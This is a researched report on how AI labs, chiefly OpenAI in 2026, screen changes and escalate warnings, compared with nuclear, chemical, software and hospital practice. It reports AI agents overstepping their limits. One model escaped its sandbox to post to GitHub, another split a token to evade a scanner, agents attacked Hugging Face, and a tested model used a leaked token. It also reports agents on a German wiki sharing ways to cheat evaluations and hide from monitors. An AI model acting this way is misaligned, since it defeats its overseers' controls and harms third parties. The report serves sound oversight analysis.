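In late 2022, Microsoft tested a new version of its Bing search engine on some users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did this without the joint board's approval. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that the test had included an early version of GPT-4 and had run without the joint board's prior review. According to *The Optimist* (2025), journalist Keach Hagey's book about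 OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, nobody told OpenAI's own board of directors that the test had skipped the review. An independent director heard about it from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

The other dispute concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper version that could handle longer texts, which OpenAI announced in November 2023. Hagey reports that Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said the model did not need to go through the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who said he had not told Altman this.

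These accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with Altman or with the company, and a misunderstanding could explain the conversation about GPT-4 Turbo. Neither release is known to have caused serious harm because of a skipped review. It was reasonable to doubt that a small test counted as a release, or that a variant of an approved model counted as a new one. It was also reasonable to want a review, because a limited test in one country still puts a model in front of real users, and a longer memory can change what people can do with a model.

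Murati's check took one question and apparently worked, because she asked the person whose opinion Altman had cited instead of accepting a second-hand "no". A written record of who had decided that the review was unnecessary, and why, would have let anyone at the company make the same check. OpenAI's current framework gives ambiguous cases to a named group. This addresses the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo better than the one over India, because somebody still has to recognise a case as ambiguous and bring it to the group.

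### The eight questions at a nuclear plant

American nuclear plants have worked with a formal screening rule for decades. A plant's licence rests on a long safety report, which describes the plant and analyses what could go wrong with it. Under a federal regulation known as 10 CFR 50.59, the operator may change the plant or its procedures without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first, unless the change alters the technical specifications in the licence or the operator answers yes to any of eight questions. In plain words, would the change:

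1. make an accident that the report analyses more than minimally more frequent?
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely?
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse?
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse?
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not analyse?
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse?
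7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. depart from a method of calculation on which the safety report relies?

Industry guidance has engineers first screen out changes that do not adversely affect any safety-related function in the report. The operator's staff do all of this themselves. They must keep a written evaluation explaining each "no" and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, and inspectors examine a sample.

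A 1999 revision added the word "minimal". Read literally, the older rule required the NRC's approval for any increase in risk, however slight, so the NRC would have had to review many trivial changes. The newer wording reduces false alarms, but the safety report is updated as the plant changes, so a series of minimal increases can add up.

Questions five, six and eight have no obvious counterpart in most of the labs' triggers. They catch a change that makes the old analysis irrelevant, even if nobody can say it makes the plant more dangerous. At an AI lab, the equivalent of question eight might be whether a change affects a test or monitor that the lab's safety case relies on. If the change were a grader that reads the chain of thought, an engineer could answer yes without judging whether it would do harm.

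#### San Onofre

In 2009 and 2010, Southern California Edison replaced the steam generators at its San Onofre nuclear plant. These are vessels as tall as a building, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils other water into steam. The new ones, from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries, each had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, used a different alloy, and had no central supporting column. Edison asked the NRC to amend some related technical specifications, but its engineers worked through the eight questions for the design as a whole and concluded that the design needed no approval.

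On 31 January 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked a small amount of radioactive steam after less than a year of use. Inspectors found that tubes had been rubbing against each other, and eight later failed pressure tests. Mitsubishi's computer model had underestimated how fast steam would flow between the tubes, and the supports did not stop the tubes from vibrating in one direction. Edison never restarted either reactor and closed the plant in June 2013.

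An Edison executive had written to Mitsubishi in 2004 that the new generators would not be like-for-like replacements. The company later pointed out, correctly, that the rule does not require them to be, since the operator only has to be able to answer no to the questions. NRC inspectors looked at Edison's evaluation in 2009 and did not object, but after the leak an agency team doubted that Edison had dealt properly with changes in its methods of calculation. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2014 that the inspectors had missed an opportunity to find shortcomings in 2009. The agency did not settle whether Edison should have applied for a licence amendment.

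A full review might not have prevented the leak. To find the error, the NRC's staff would probably have had to question Mitsubishi's flow calculations, which specialists at both Mitsubishi and Edison had accepted. This makes San Onofre weaker evidence for the value of fuller reviews.

The case is better evidence that a screening rule can influence the design of what it screens. According to Mitsubishi's own analysis of the causes, its engineers considered changes that would have reduced the vibration by making the steam less dry. But these changes might have made the design harder to justify under 10 CFR 50.59. Mitsubishi also gave other reasons for rejecting them, so the rule may not have been decisive. Still, when a fuller review takes a year, engineers have a reason to choose a design that avoids it, even if another design is safer. Something similar could happen at a lab if editing an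 old environment needs no review but building a sounder one does.

### Replacement in kind at chemical plants

Chemical companies learned to control small changes after a series of disasters, of which Flixborough in England is the best known. In March 1974, workers at the Nypro plant there found a crack in one of six large reactors connected in a row. Managers had the reactor removed and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, so production could resume within days. The staff who designed the pipe drew it full size in chalk on the workshop floor but did not calculate the forces on it. The plant had no qualified mechanical engineer, because the company had not yet replaced the last one. On 1 June the pipe gave way, and the escaping vapour exploded and killed 28 people.

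The official inquiry found that those involved had treated the pipe as a routine plumbing job. They made the larger decision, to keep running without the damaged reactor, under pressure to restart. Nobody saw that connecting the two reactors on either side of the gap was a separate design problem. OpenAI made the same kind of unnoticed decision in July 2026, when its leaders asked whether the package store was safe to switch back on.

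Since 1992, an American rule has required companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to have a written procedure for managing change. Before changing equipment, chemicals or procedures, staff must set out the change's technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The rule also covers temporary changes, so the pipe at Flixborough would have needed such a review. The exception is a "replacement in kind", meaning one that satisfies the design specification, such as an identical pump. Without this exemption, even routine repairs would need a review.

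The exemption depends on somebody knowing the specification. In 2005, contractors at BP's Texas City refinery took apart some piping for maintenance and, when they reassembled it, put a carbon steel pipe elbow where one made of a stronger alloy belonged. The elbows were the same size and shape, so as far as the workers could see, they had put back what they had taken out. About three months later, hot hydrogen had weakened the carbon steel elbow enough to burst, and the fire caused $30 million of damage. The US Chemical Safety Board investigated and recommended testing the metal of such parts before a plant restarts, which is a better safeguard than asking workers to check more carefully.

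AI labs also make replacements in kind. An engineer might swap a grader for a newer version of the same model, or copy a settings file from one training run to another. The replacement has the same name and fits in the same place, but staff can call it "in kind" only if somebody has written down what the original had to do. If a grader's specification doesn't restrict what the grader may read, a version that reads the chain of thought will still meet the specification.

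### CrowdStrike's lighter path for data

The security company CrowdStrike makes software that runs deep inside the Windows operating system and watches for attacks. In 2024 it released changes in two ways. New versions of the program went through extensive testing and a gradual rollout, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small data files, which specified the suspicious behaviour to look for, went to everyone at once after an automatic check. Speed mattered for these files because attackers change their methods quickly, and a customer who waits a week for a new file is exposed in the meantime.

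On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. CrowdStrike's later analysis traced the crash to the file's template, which had 21 input fields, while the program supplied only 20 values. Earlier files had accepted anything in the last field, so the program never tried to read it. The July file was the first to need a particular value there, which made the program look for a 21st value in memory it should not have read. A fault in the automatic check let the file through. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but most of the affected machines could not start up properly, and people often had to repair them by hand.

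CrowdStrike had decided long before that data files as a class were low-risk, and their record supported that view until July. Nobody seems to have misjudged this individual change. The earlier decision was based on the type of file and overlooked the danger, which lay in what the program would do with it. CrowdStrike has since begun to release such files in stages and lets customers control when they receive them. A staged release could have limited the damage to the first few machines, though it would not have found the mismatch in advance.

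System prompts are similar. They are plain text that anyone can edit, and edits take effect in minutes and change how a very powerful program behaves. A lab that tests model weights for weeks but gives prompts only a quick read is relying on the same distinction that CrowdStrike did.

### The proposer decides how serious the change is

In most of these systems, the people who want a change also classify it. Edison's engineers answered the eight questions about Edison's generators. The Flixborough staff who saw the pipe as plumbing were trying to restart production. Anthropic decides whether its own model is significantly more capable, and OpenAI decides whether an old report still applies. CrowdStrike differs somewhat because it classified a whole category of changes in advance, but it was also judging its own product.

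This arrangement makes sense because the proposer usually knows the change best and is already working on it, and an outsider who had to classify 2,000 changes a week would soon be overwhelmed. Part of the problem is that proposers have an incentive to answer "no", which avoids a delay and has no downside for them that day. Even honest proposers can misjudge a change, since they may not know who else relies on what they are changing.

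Labs can reduce the problem while still letting the proposer answer first. They can ask questions of fact instead of judgement, preferably ones that software can check, such as whether the edited file controls what a grader receives. Changes to shared logs or a shared package store could need a second answer from a team that uses them. Someone outside the project could reread a random sample of the "no" answers, as the NRC's inspectors do. But factual questions don't cover new kinds of failure, the other team may be as busy as the proposer, and the NRC's inspectors at San Onofre read the evaluation and let it pass.

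Independent reviewers can still be wrong or tired of false alarms. The reviewers at Anthropic who dismissed correct flags, for example, were a separate check on the environments. A rule about when reviewers may dismiss a flag addresses this problem more directly than another layer of reviewers would.

### What software surveys say about heavier review

DORA, a research programme now part of Google, has produced the largest body of evidence against the obvious response to all these failures, which is to send more changes to a board of senior people outside the team. The programme has surveyed tens of thousands of software workers. It measures how often a team releases changes, how long each change takes to reach users, how quickly the team recovers from a failure, and what share of its changes fail.

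*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported that teams that needed approval from an outside manager or board released less often, took longer over each change and recovered more slowly, and that their share of failed changes was no lower. It concluded that such approval was worse than having no approval process at all. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be in its group of low performers, and again found no link to fewer failures. The researchers favour review by a colleague on the same team, backed by automatic tests.

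A board might not help, for several plausible reasons. Its members are often too far from the work to spot a subtle fault. If it meets once a week, teams save up their changes and release them together, so it is harder to tell which one caused a failure. A long queue also slows urgent repairs.

These findings, however, are correlations from surveys. Respondents report both their approval process and their results, so people frustrated by a slow process may also report worse results. Cause could also run the other way, if companies add approval boards after a run of bad failures. Banks and hospitals tend to have both more approvals and older software, and researchers can only partly adjust for such differences in survey data. The finding may still be right, but settling the matter would take an experiment, such as one that randomly assigned similar changes to a board or a colleague for review.

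For an AI lab, a bigger problem is how the surveys define failure. DORA counts a change as a failure if it visibly harms a service and needs prompt repair. Suppose 100 of a team's 1,000 changes in a year fail by this definition, and one of them is a disaster worse than the other 99 combined. A board that prevented the disaster would lower the failure rate only from 10% to 9.9%. That improvement would not have shown up in the 2019 survey, because respondents chose from broad ranges, the lowest of which was 0 to 15%.

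The surveys are therefore decent evidence about the ordinary changes that make up most of a lab's work, and they suggest that sending all of these to a central board would mostly cause delay. They are much weaker evidence about faults that go unnoticed for months, such as a grader reading a model's reasoning. They also don't cover the kind of review that would suit such faults, in which a specialist in model training checks the few changes that affect what graders see and answers within a day. Labs could record how long these reviews take and how many faults they find, but none has published such results.

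## Getting a warning to someone who can stop the work

Screening rules apply to changes before they take effect, but many warnings come later, when the work is already running and a log, a test result or a model's behaviour looks wrong. A person or an automated monitor has to notice the problem, and someone has to classify it, for instance as ordinary cheating by a model or as a security breach. The warning then has to reach a person with the authority to stop the work, and that person has to decide whether to stop it. After a stop, someone has to decide when it is safe to restart.

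Work on a real problem continues if the lab fails to notice the problem, classify it correctly, notify someone who can stop the work, or decide to stop. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, only 66% of real problems lead to a stop (0.9 to the power of 4). Raising one step to 99% brings the total to 72%, so a lab that improves only its monitoring may gain less than it expects.

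Classification is easy to overlook because it doesn't feel like a decision to most people. A researcher who describes an odd log as "the model cheating again" also decides which colleagues will hear about it, without meaning to.

### OpenAI's protocol of August 2026

In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI described a new way to escalate such warnings. Part of it was already in use, but much of it was still planned.

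| Step | In place by late August 2026 | Planned or being built |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Automated monitors on training and evaluations of frontier models | Monitors on all work in which a model can use tools |
| Classifying | A top category of alert, for example when a model crosses a critical security boundary | Severity levels that define what staff must escalate and how they must respond |
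| Notifying | Notice to security and research staff, with a goal of 30 minutes; round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts | A more specific list of teams that must take part |
| Deciding | Paged staff may end an experiment, and should pause it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the flag is false | Stated decision rights; automatic shutdown if nobody answers the page |
| Restarting | Case-by-case restrictions on the models and workloads involved in the incident | Stated authority to approve a restart |

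The two half-hour periods follow one another, so an experiment could run for an hour after a monitor flags it. That is much faster than on 19 July, when responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs, but it may still be slow compared with the agents. On 11 July, agents obtained a Hugging Face server's internal settings at 04:38 UTC and posted live credentials from it on their message board 26 minutes later. A pause an hour after 04:38 would have been too late to keep those credentials secret, but more than ten hours before the first confirmed command that agents ran on Hugging Face's servers.

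The 30-minute rule applies to warnings from monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI also planned to cover warnings from employees and from network tools like the one that raised the alarm on 27 June, but it was less definite about these.

OpenAI also still planned to clarify who may pause or terminate affected work, although paged staff could already end an experiment. Until it does, an engineer who gets paged and a research lead who wants the run to finish might each believe that the decision is theirs.

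### Pausing unless the flag is shown to be false

In June, the on-call staff asked whether they had to stop the evaluation, and advised that they did not. Under the August protocol, staff paged about a severe alert must instead ask whether they can justify continuing. This change affects the answer only when staff are still unsure after half an hour of investigation, which is probably common with behaviour that nobody has seen before.

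The arithmetic for reviews also supports a pause in most of these unclear cases. If a pause costs $40,000 and would prevent $4 million of harm, pausing makes sense whenever the chance of a real problem is above 1%. Even a responder who is 90% sure that a flag is a false alarm should therefore pause the run.

The default also protects the person making the decision. An engineer who stops an expensive run on a hunch may have to defend that choice to annoyed colleagues. If a written rule called for the pause, she only has to show that she followed it.

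The cost of a pause depends heavily on what is running. Suppose each pause lasts 12 hours and a chip costs $2 an hour. Pausing an evaluation on 100 chips wastes $2,400, while pausing a training run on 10,000 chips wastes $240,000, before counting any delay to a release. Ten unnecessary pauses a month would be a nuisance for the evaluation team but would cost the training team $2.4 million. A lab could reasonably wait longer than 30 minutes before pausing a large training run, as long as it can cut the run's network access in the meantime.

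Staff also face pressure to avoid expensive pauses. They can avoid one by giving an alert a lower severity, so that nobody gets paged, or by accepting a weak explanation as proof of a false alarm. OpenAI requires responders to reach their verdict "conclusively", but has not said what evidence is enough or whether anyone rechecks the verdict. The responders who traced the June alert to a known evaluation might have considered that explanation conclusive.

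### Two cases in which people stopped the work

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) quickly stopped a test in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) described in a post about outside evaluations of its models. On 25 July, the institute began a routine test in which agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a hidden flag. The institute gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It told them which networks they could attack and named some they could not, but did not explain what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

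The institute later identified 19 events in which agents had gone beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest involved another lab's models. In one of the two, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that an agent from the other lab had left in public, and registered accounts with outside companies. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet, although the setup did not work.

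On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. Staff stopped the related evaluations, isolated the machines and contained the activity within about an hour. They informed OpenAI on 3 August, six days later.

The hour is impressive, but it is counted from detection, when the test had already been running for three days. The institute also had advantages that a lab often lacks. It had no release date to meet, and OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face attack only a week earlier, so a strange data transfer from a hacking test was unlikely to look routine. In response to this case and a similar one at the testing company Irregular, OpenAI promised to review the terms it agrees with outside testers, including when to stop a test and when to notify each other.

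*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes OpenAI's other pause, which was slower and more deliberate and involved an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring, and they saw behaviour that tests before deployment had missed. When told to improve a public benchmark and report the results only on Slack, the model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results on GitHub because it was following the benchmark's instructions. In another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access token, so the model split the token in two and reassembled it later so that the scanner would not detect it.

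OpenAI suspended internal access. It turned the observed failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. Before restoring limited access, staff replayed some of the earlier situations with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be low severity.

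OpenAI handled this restart much better than the one on 7 July, when it resumed its cybersecurity evaluations after repairing the package store. Staff fixed a fault both times, but this time they also checked whether the model would misbehave again. OpenAI has not said who ordered the pause, how long staff took to order it or whether anyone objected, so the case provides little evidence about how staff pass on warnings inside the company. The case also had narrow effects. OpenAI published its account on 20 July, the day it connected its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. By then, it had learned to monitor whole sessions of one persistent model, but it tested another without such a monitor.

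### Emergency teams in hospitals

Hospitals have tested a similar arrangement in a randomised trial. Patients on ordinary wards often show warning signs for hours before their hearts stop. Traditionally, a nurse who noticed these signs called a junior doctor, who decided whether to call a senior one. Many hospitals now have rapid-response teams of intensive care specialists, and any member of staff can call them directly when a patient meets a written criterion, such as a pulse above 140. The criteria usually also include serious worry about a patient who meets none of the others.

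In the MERIT trial, published in The Lancet in 2005, Hillman and colleagues randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce such a team or carry on as before. Staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new teams, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

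A likely reason is that staff called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care. The trial also lasted just six months after the teams started, and results improved in both groups, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Later reviews disagree, largely because they include different kinds of studies. Chan and colleagues (2010) combined 18 studies and found about a third fewer cardiac arrests outside intensive care among adults, but no clear fall in hospital deaths. Maharaj and colleagues (2015) combined 29 and found 13% fewer deaths among adults. Most of these studies compared a hospital before and after it introduced a team, and hospital care was improving anyway. The teams also often agree with very ill patients not to attempt resuscitation, and these patients' deaths may then not be counted as cardiac arrests, which may explain part of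 the fall in arrests. A 2021 Cochrane review based its conclusions on four randomised trials and found, with low confidence, that such systems may make little or no difference to deaths.

The 30% figure is probably the most useful result for a lab. The nurses had clear triggers and explicit permission to call, which is roughly what OpenAI's planned severity levels would give its staff, but most of the time they still did not call. Automatic paging avoids this when a monitor can recognise the problem. When only a person has noticed it, as in late May, the lab still depends on that person to pass it on.

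### Why people who notice something stay silent

Many employees keep worries to themselves. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 people in consulting, finance, media and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. They most often feared that others would think badly of them. Even in aviation, where training encourages crews to challenge each other, Bienefeld and Grote (2012) found that crew members at a European airline stayed silent in about half the situations where they thought they should speak up.

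Telling people to speak up may not be enough. Raemer and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned practising anaesthetists to attend a workshop on speaking up either before or after a simulated operation, and the workshop made no measurable difference to whether they challenged a colleague's bad decision. In another simulation, with 55 medical students, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) found that a senior person's manner had a large effect. When the surgeon had encouraged students to voice concerns, 82% spoke up about the surgeon's deliberate mistake, compared with 30% when the surgeon had discouraged it.

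Researchers at a frontier lab have more standing than medical students and can often find another job within days. But they may own shares in the company and like their colleagues, and many would hesitate to stop a run that a hundred people are waiting for. How managers respond to mistaken warnings probably matters most, because most warnings will be mistaken. If a manager thanks someone for stopping an evaluation that turned out to be harmless, others learn that they won't be punished for a mistaken warning.

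Labs also have formal channels for concerns. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), staff should first raise worries about AI safety in ordinary discussions. If that fails, they can go to the compliance team or use an "Integrity Line" that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance staff then consult experts and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or a committee of the board.

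OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns differently from misconduct such as fraud. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigates it and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, it conducts a review that has no stated deadlines and that it says is not a formal investigation. The reviewers ask whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision that the concern is about, with enough information. If so, they can close the case, even if the employee thinks the decision was dangerous.

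This is defensible, because compliance officers are poorly placed to overrule engineers on a technical question, and reasonable people disagree about many safety decisions. The channel is therefore best at catching warnings that never reached the right person. It offers less to people like the two employees who reportedly emailed top executives about monitoring, because the executives had heard the objection and rejected it. This kind of review also couldn't stop an evaluation that is going wrong right now.

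Since January 2026, California law has required large AI developers to give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report concerns. Developers must also send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern and share the reports with directors at least every quarter.

### Who can overrule the safety group?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from several parts of the company, assesses what frontier models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and makes recommendations to leadership. Under the April 2025 Preparedness Framework, leadership makes the final decision and can accept a risk that the group advised against, or decide without the group taking part. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

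An advisory role makes one person clearly responsible for the result and prevents a committee from blocking a release simply by failing to agree. But the person who weighs the warning also answers for the release date. The board can check that person's decision only if it hears about the disagreement before the model is in use, and the Bing test in India showed that directors may learn of a skipped review by chance.

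A lab can reduce the problem by requiring more authority to continue work than to stop it. The on-call engineer could pause an evaluation alone, but restarting it over the safety group's objection would require a written reason from an executive and a notice to the board. OpenAI's paging rule already goes some way towards letting the engineer pause alone. Its safeguards on restarting are harder to judge, because the company has not said who will be able to approve a restart.

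### David Robinson's criticism

In October 2026, David Robinson resigned from OpenAI's safety team and published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He argued that OpenAI releases systems, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards. He said this approach is bound to produce failures, and that they grow as models become more capable.

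Robinson wanted AI companies to copy nuclear plants and major airports, which plan slowly and build in enough redundancy that an ordinary human error should not cause a disaster (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wrote that in three and a half years he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, and that he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider large changes.

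An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. He also listed improvements to security, training, outside evaluation and monitoring. His reply has some support, since OpenAI shelved the launch of an Astra model that same week because it had failed its safety tests (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). But he did not address Robinson's point about staff with experience in other dangerous industries.

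The strongest defence of trial and error is that nobody can list in advance everything a new kind of model will do. OpenAI made this argument about its long-running model, whose tricks staff discovered only because they were using it. Robinson's demand for redundancy is compatible with this argument, since redundancy matters most when surprises are likely. A lab can test a model on a small scale and still ensure that no single mistaken judgement decides what happens next.

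On 27 June, a single judgement seems to have decided the outcome. A redundant escalation path would also have sent the alert to a second group, such as researchers who study models' behaviour, and let either group stop the run. As with two screens used side by side, this would help less if both groups made the same mistakes, for instance because they relied on the same summary of the alert. The second group would also be paged at night and face the same risk of alarm fatigue.

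Robinson concluded that outsiders have to provide part of the solution by strengthening the incentives for safety. They can only do this if they learn what went wrong.

### The German wiki

For about two months in 2026, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German website about programming, as a message board. Nolan reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that independent researchers calling themselves the Nightingale collective found more than 15,000 edits by agents, which traded tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted directions to a backup page.

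The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. OpenAI said nothing publicly until Reuters reported the story on 4 September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the denial did not cover executives.

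OpenAI explained that it had handled the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning a model had not done what people intended. It had followed its security incident procedure only in the Hugging Face case. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, because the Hugging Face case harmed another company's security, while the wiki incident looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

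But the distinction had large practical effects. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after discovering it. It apparently felt less urgency about the wiki, which was treated as research, even though the agents were using somebody else's website and its moderators were trying to remove them. The agents behaved much the same way in both cases, sharing ways to cheat and get around controls. Classifying the cases by the harm done so far put a warning about future harm in the slower category.

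On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing such cases, along with six reports of misbehaviour. Any employee can now flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams place on one of three tracks. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents*, give the deadlines:

| Track | Public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within 6 business days |
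| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer; an early notice is possible |

An employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The rules are voluntary, and security or legal obligations can delay disclosure of the details.

These rules are an improvement, mainly because an employee no longer has to prove harm before asking for disclosure. But the wiki involved a third party and thousands of messages, so it might well have gone on the track that has no fixed deadline. Appeals also go to the senior leaders, which would not reassure anyone who believes the employees' account of the wiki.

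The six reports suggest that noticing misbehaviour is still slow. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months. But one describes a model uploading files to a public website without permission in October 2025. If both dates are right, OpenAI took at least five months to notice.

### Legal deadlines

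The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice that OpenAI has signed specifies how many days providers have to report. California's law has its own deadlines, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law or code | What the company must report | Deadline |
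|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| | A death | 10 days |
| | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York | Safety incident | 72 hours |

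These reports go to authorities, and the public may never see them. The categories also mostly describe harm that has already happened. The Next Web notes that a dormant wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into any of the European categories. Even so, the Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI, though it would not say when. California's categories include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover events like these.

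The deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, so meeting them depends on the same escalation path as a decision to stop. If staff treat an event as a research finding, nobody may think to ask whether the law requires a report. It can also be unclear when a company "knows" something that one team has seen but the company's leaders have not, as with the message board in May.

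## Imagining failure before a decision: the pre-mortem

Escalation depends on somebody noticing a problem, usually after the work has started. A pre-mortem is a way to collect warnings before a team commits to a plan. Members assume that the plan has already failed and list the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the exercise more than 30 years ago, largely because people keep their doubts to themselves.

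McDermott (2023), who works at the research organisation MITRE, watched Klein demonstrate at a workshop how people keep doubts to themselves. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for questions or comments, but nobody spoke. When he then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands went up. McDermott had noticed that the order of events was odd, but had assumed that Klein must have a reason.

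### Klein's procedure

The National Weather Service handout *The Pre-Mortem* lists six steps from Klein's 2003 book *The Power of Intuition*. A session takes about an hour.

1. The team gathers, already familiar with the plan, and everyone takes a few sheets of paper.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan was a complete and embarrassing disaster. The ball is too cheap to show why.
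3. Everyone spends three minutes writing down all the reasons they can think of.
4. Each person reads out one reason, and a facilitator writes it on a whiteboard. They keep going round the room until every list is empty.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and schedules another meeting for the rest.
6. Every three or four months, the team rereads the list.

Timings vary a lot. McDermott recommends two minutes for writing reasons and two more for writing what each person could do to prevent the fiasco, and finds that a session can take less than 30 minutes. At the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina, teams write in silence for up to 20 minutes and take about three hours in all, according to EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 report by contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy.

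Klein argues that when a manager asks a team what might go wrong, people still assume the plan will work, so they unconsciously limit what they consider. In a pre-mortem, the leader declares that the plan has failed, which removes that assumption. It also means that someone who points out a weakness is no longer opposing colleagues, and gets credit for spotting something the others missed.

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a project to supply algorithms to military planners. A team member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting pointed out in the pre-mortem that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops people used in the field. The developers turned out to have a much faster shortcut that they had been reluctant to mention. Klein invented the method and chose this example, and one success can't show how often pre-mortems find nothing.

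### The 30% claim

Writers on pre-mortems often say the method makes people 30% better at identifying what will go wrong. The number comes from a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to Klein, they found that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins reports in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened listed about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the finding does not support the word "correctly". A team that would otherwise have listed ten reasons would list 13, and the extra three could include the one that matters or just repeat reasons already on the list.

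The claim has changed further as people repeated it. EFCOG's report gives it as an increase of "up to 30%" in the ability to identify risks. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre Mortem* gives it as a "30% chance" of correctly identifying future outcomes, which is a different quantity.

### More reasons, less confidence, fewer failures

A pre-mortem could help people list more reasons for failure, make them less confident in a plan, or prevent real failures. A lab cares mostly about preventing failures, but researchers have mostly tested the first two effects.

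The evidence that a pre-mortem helps people think of more reasons is encouraging but mixed. In one experiment comparing it with asking for a worst-case scenario, 82 participants listed more reasons with the pre-mortem, but in another, 72 participants listed about as many either way. Some of the pre-mortem's advantage over an ordinary discussion may therefore come simply from getting people to think about failure.

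The best evidence on quality comes from Gallop's *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming. As Collins describes the experiment, 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to work on a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges, who did not know which method each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. The pre-mortem teams found significantly more risks that scored well on both, and they were better at finding the surprising problems that had occurred in the real project on which the exercise was based. This is much closer to "correctly identifying reasons" than anything in the 1989 paper, although there were only about 20 teams, all working on one scenario.

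Savannah River has the largest field record. Its teams identified 1,232 risks in 39 pre-mortems, an average of 32 each. In the projects that later compiled a full register of risks, 74% of the 425 entries came from the pre-mortem. The other 26%, over a hundred risks that the pre-mortems had missed, came from later reviews that used standard lists of topics. Because the pre-mortem came first, it was credited with every risk that both methods would have found. If the teams had started with the standard lists, those might have supplied most of the register.

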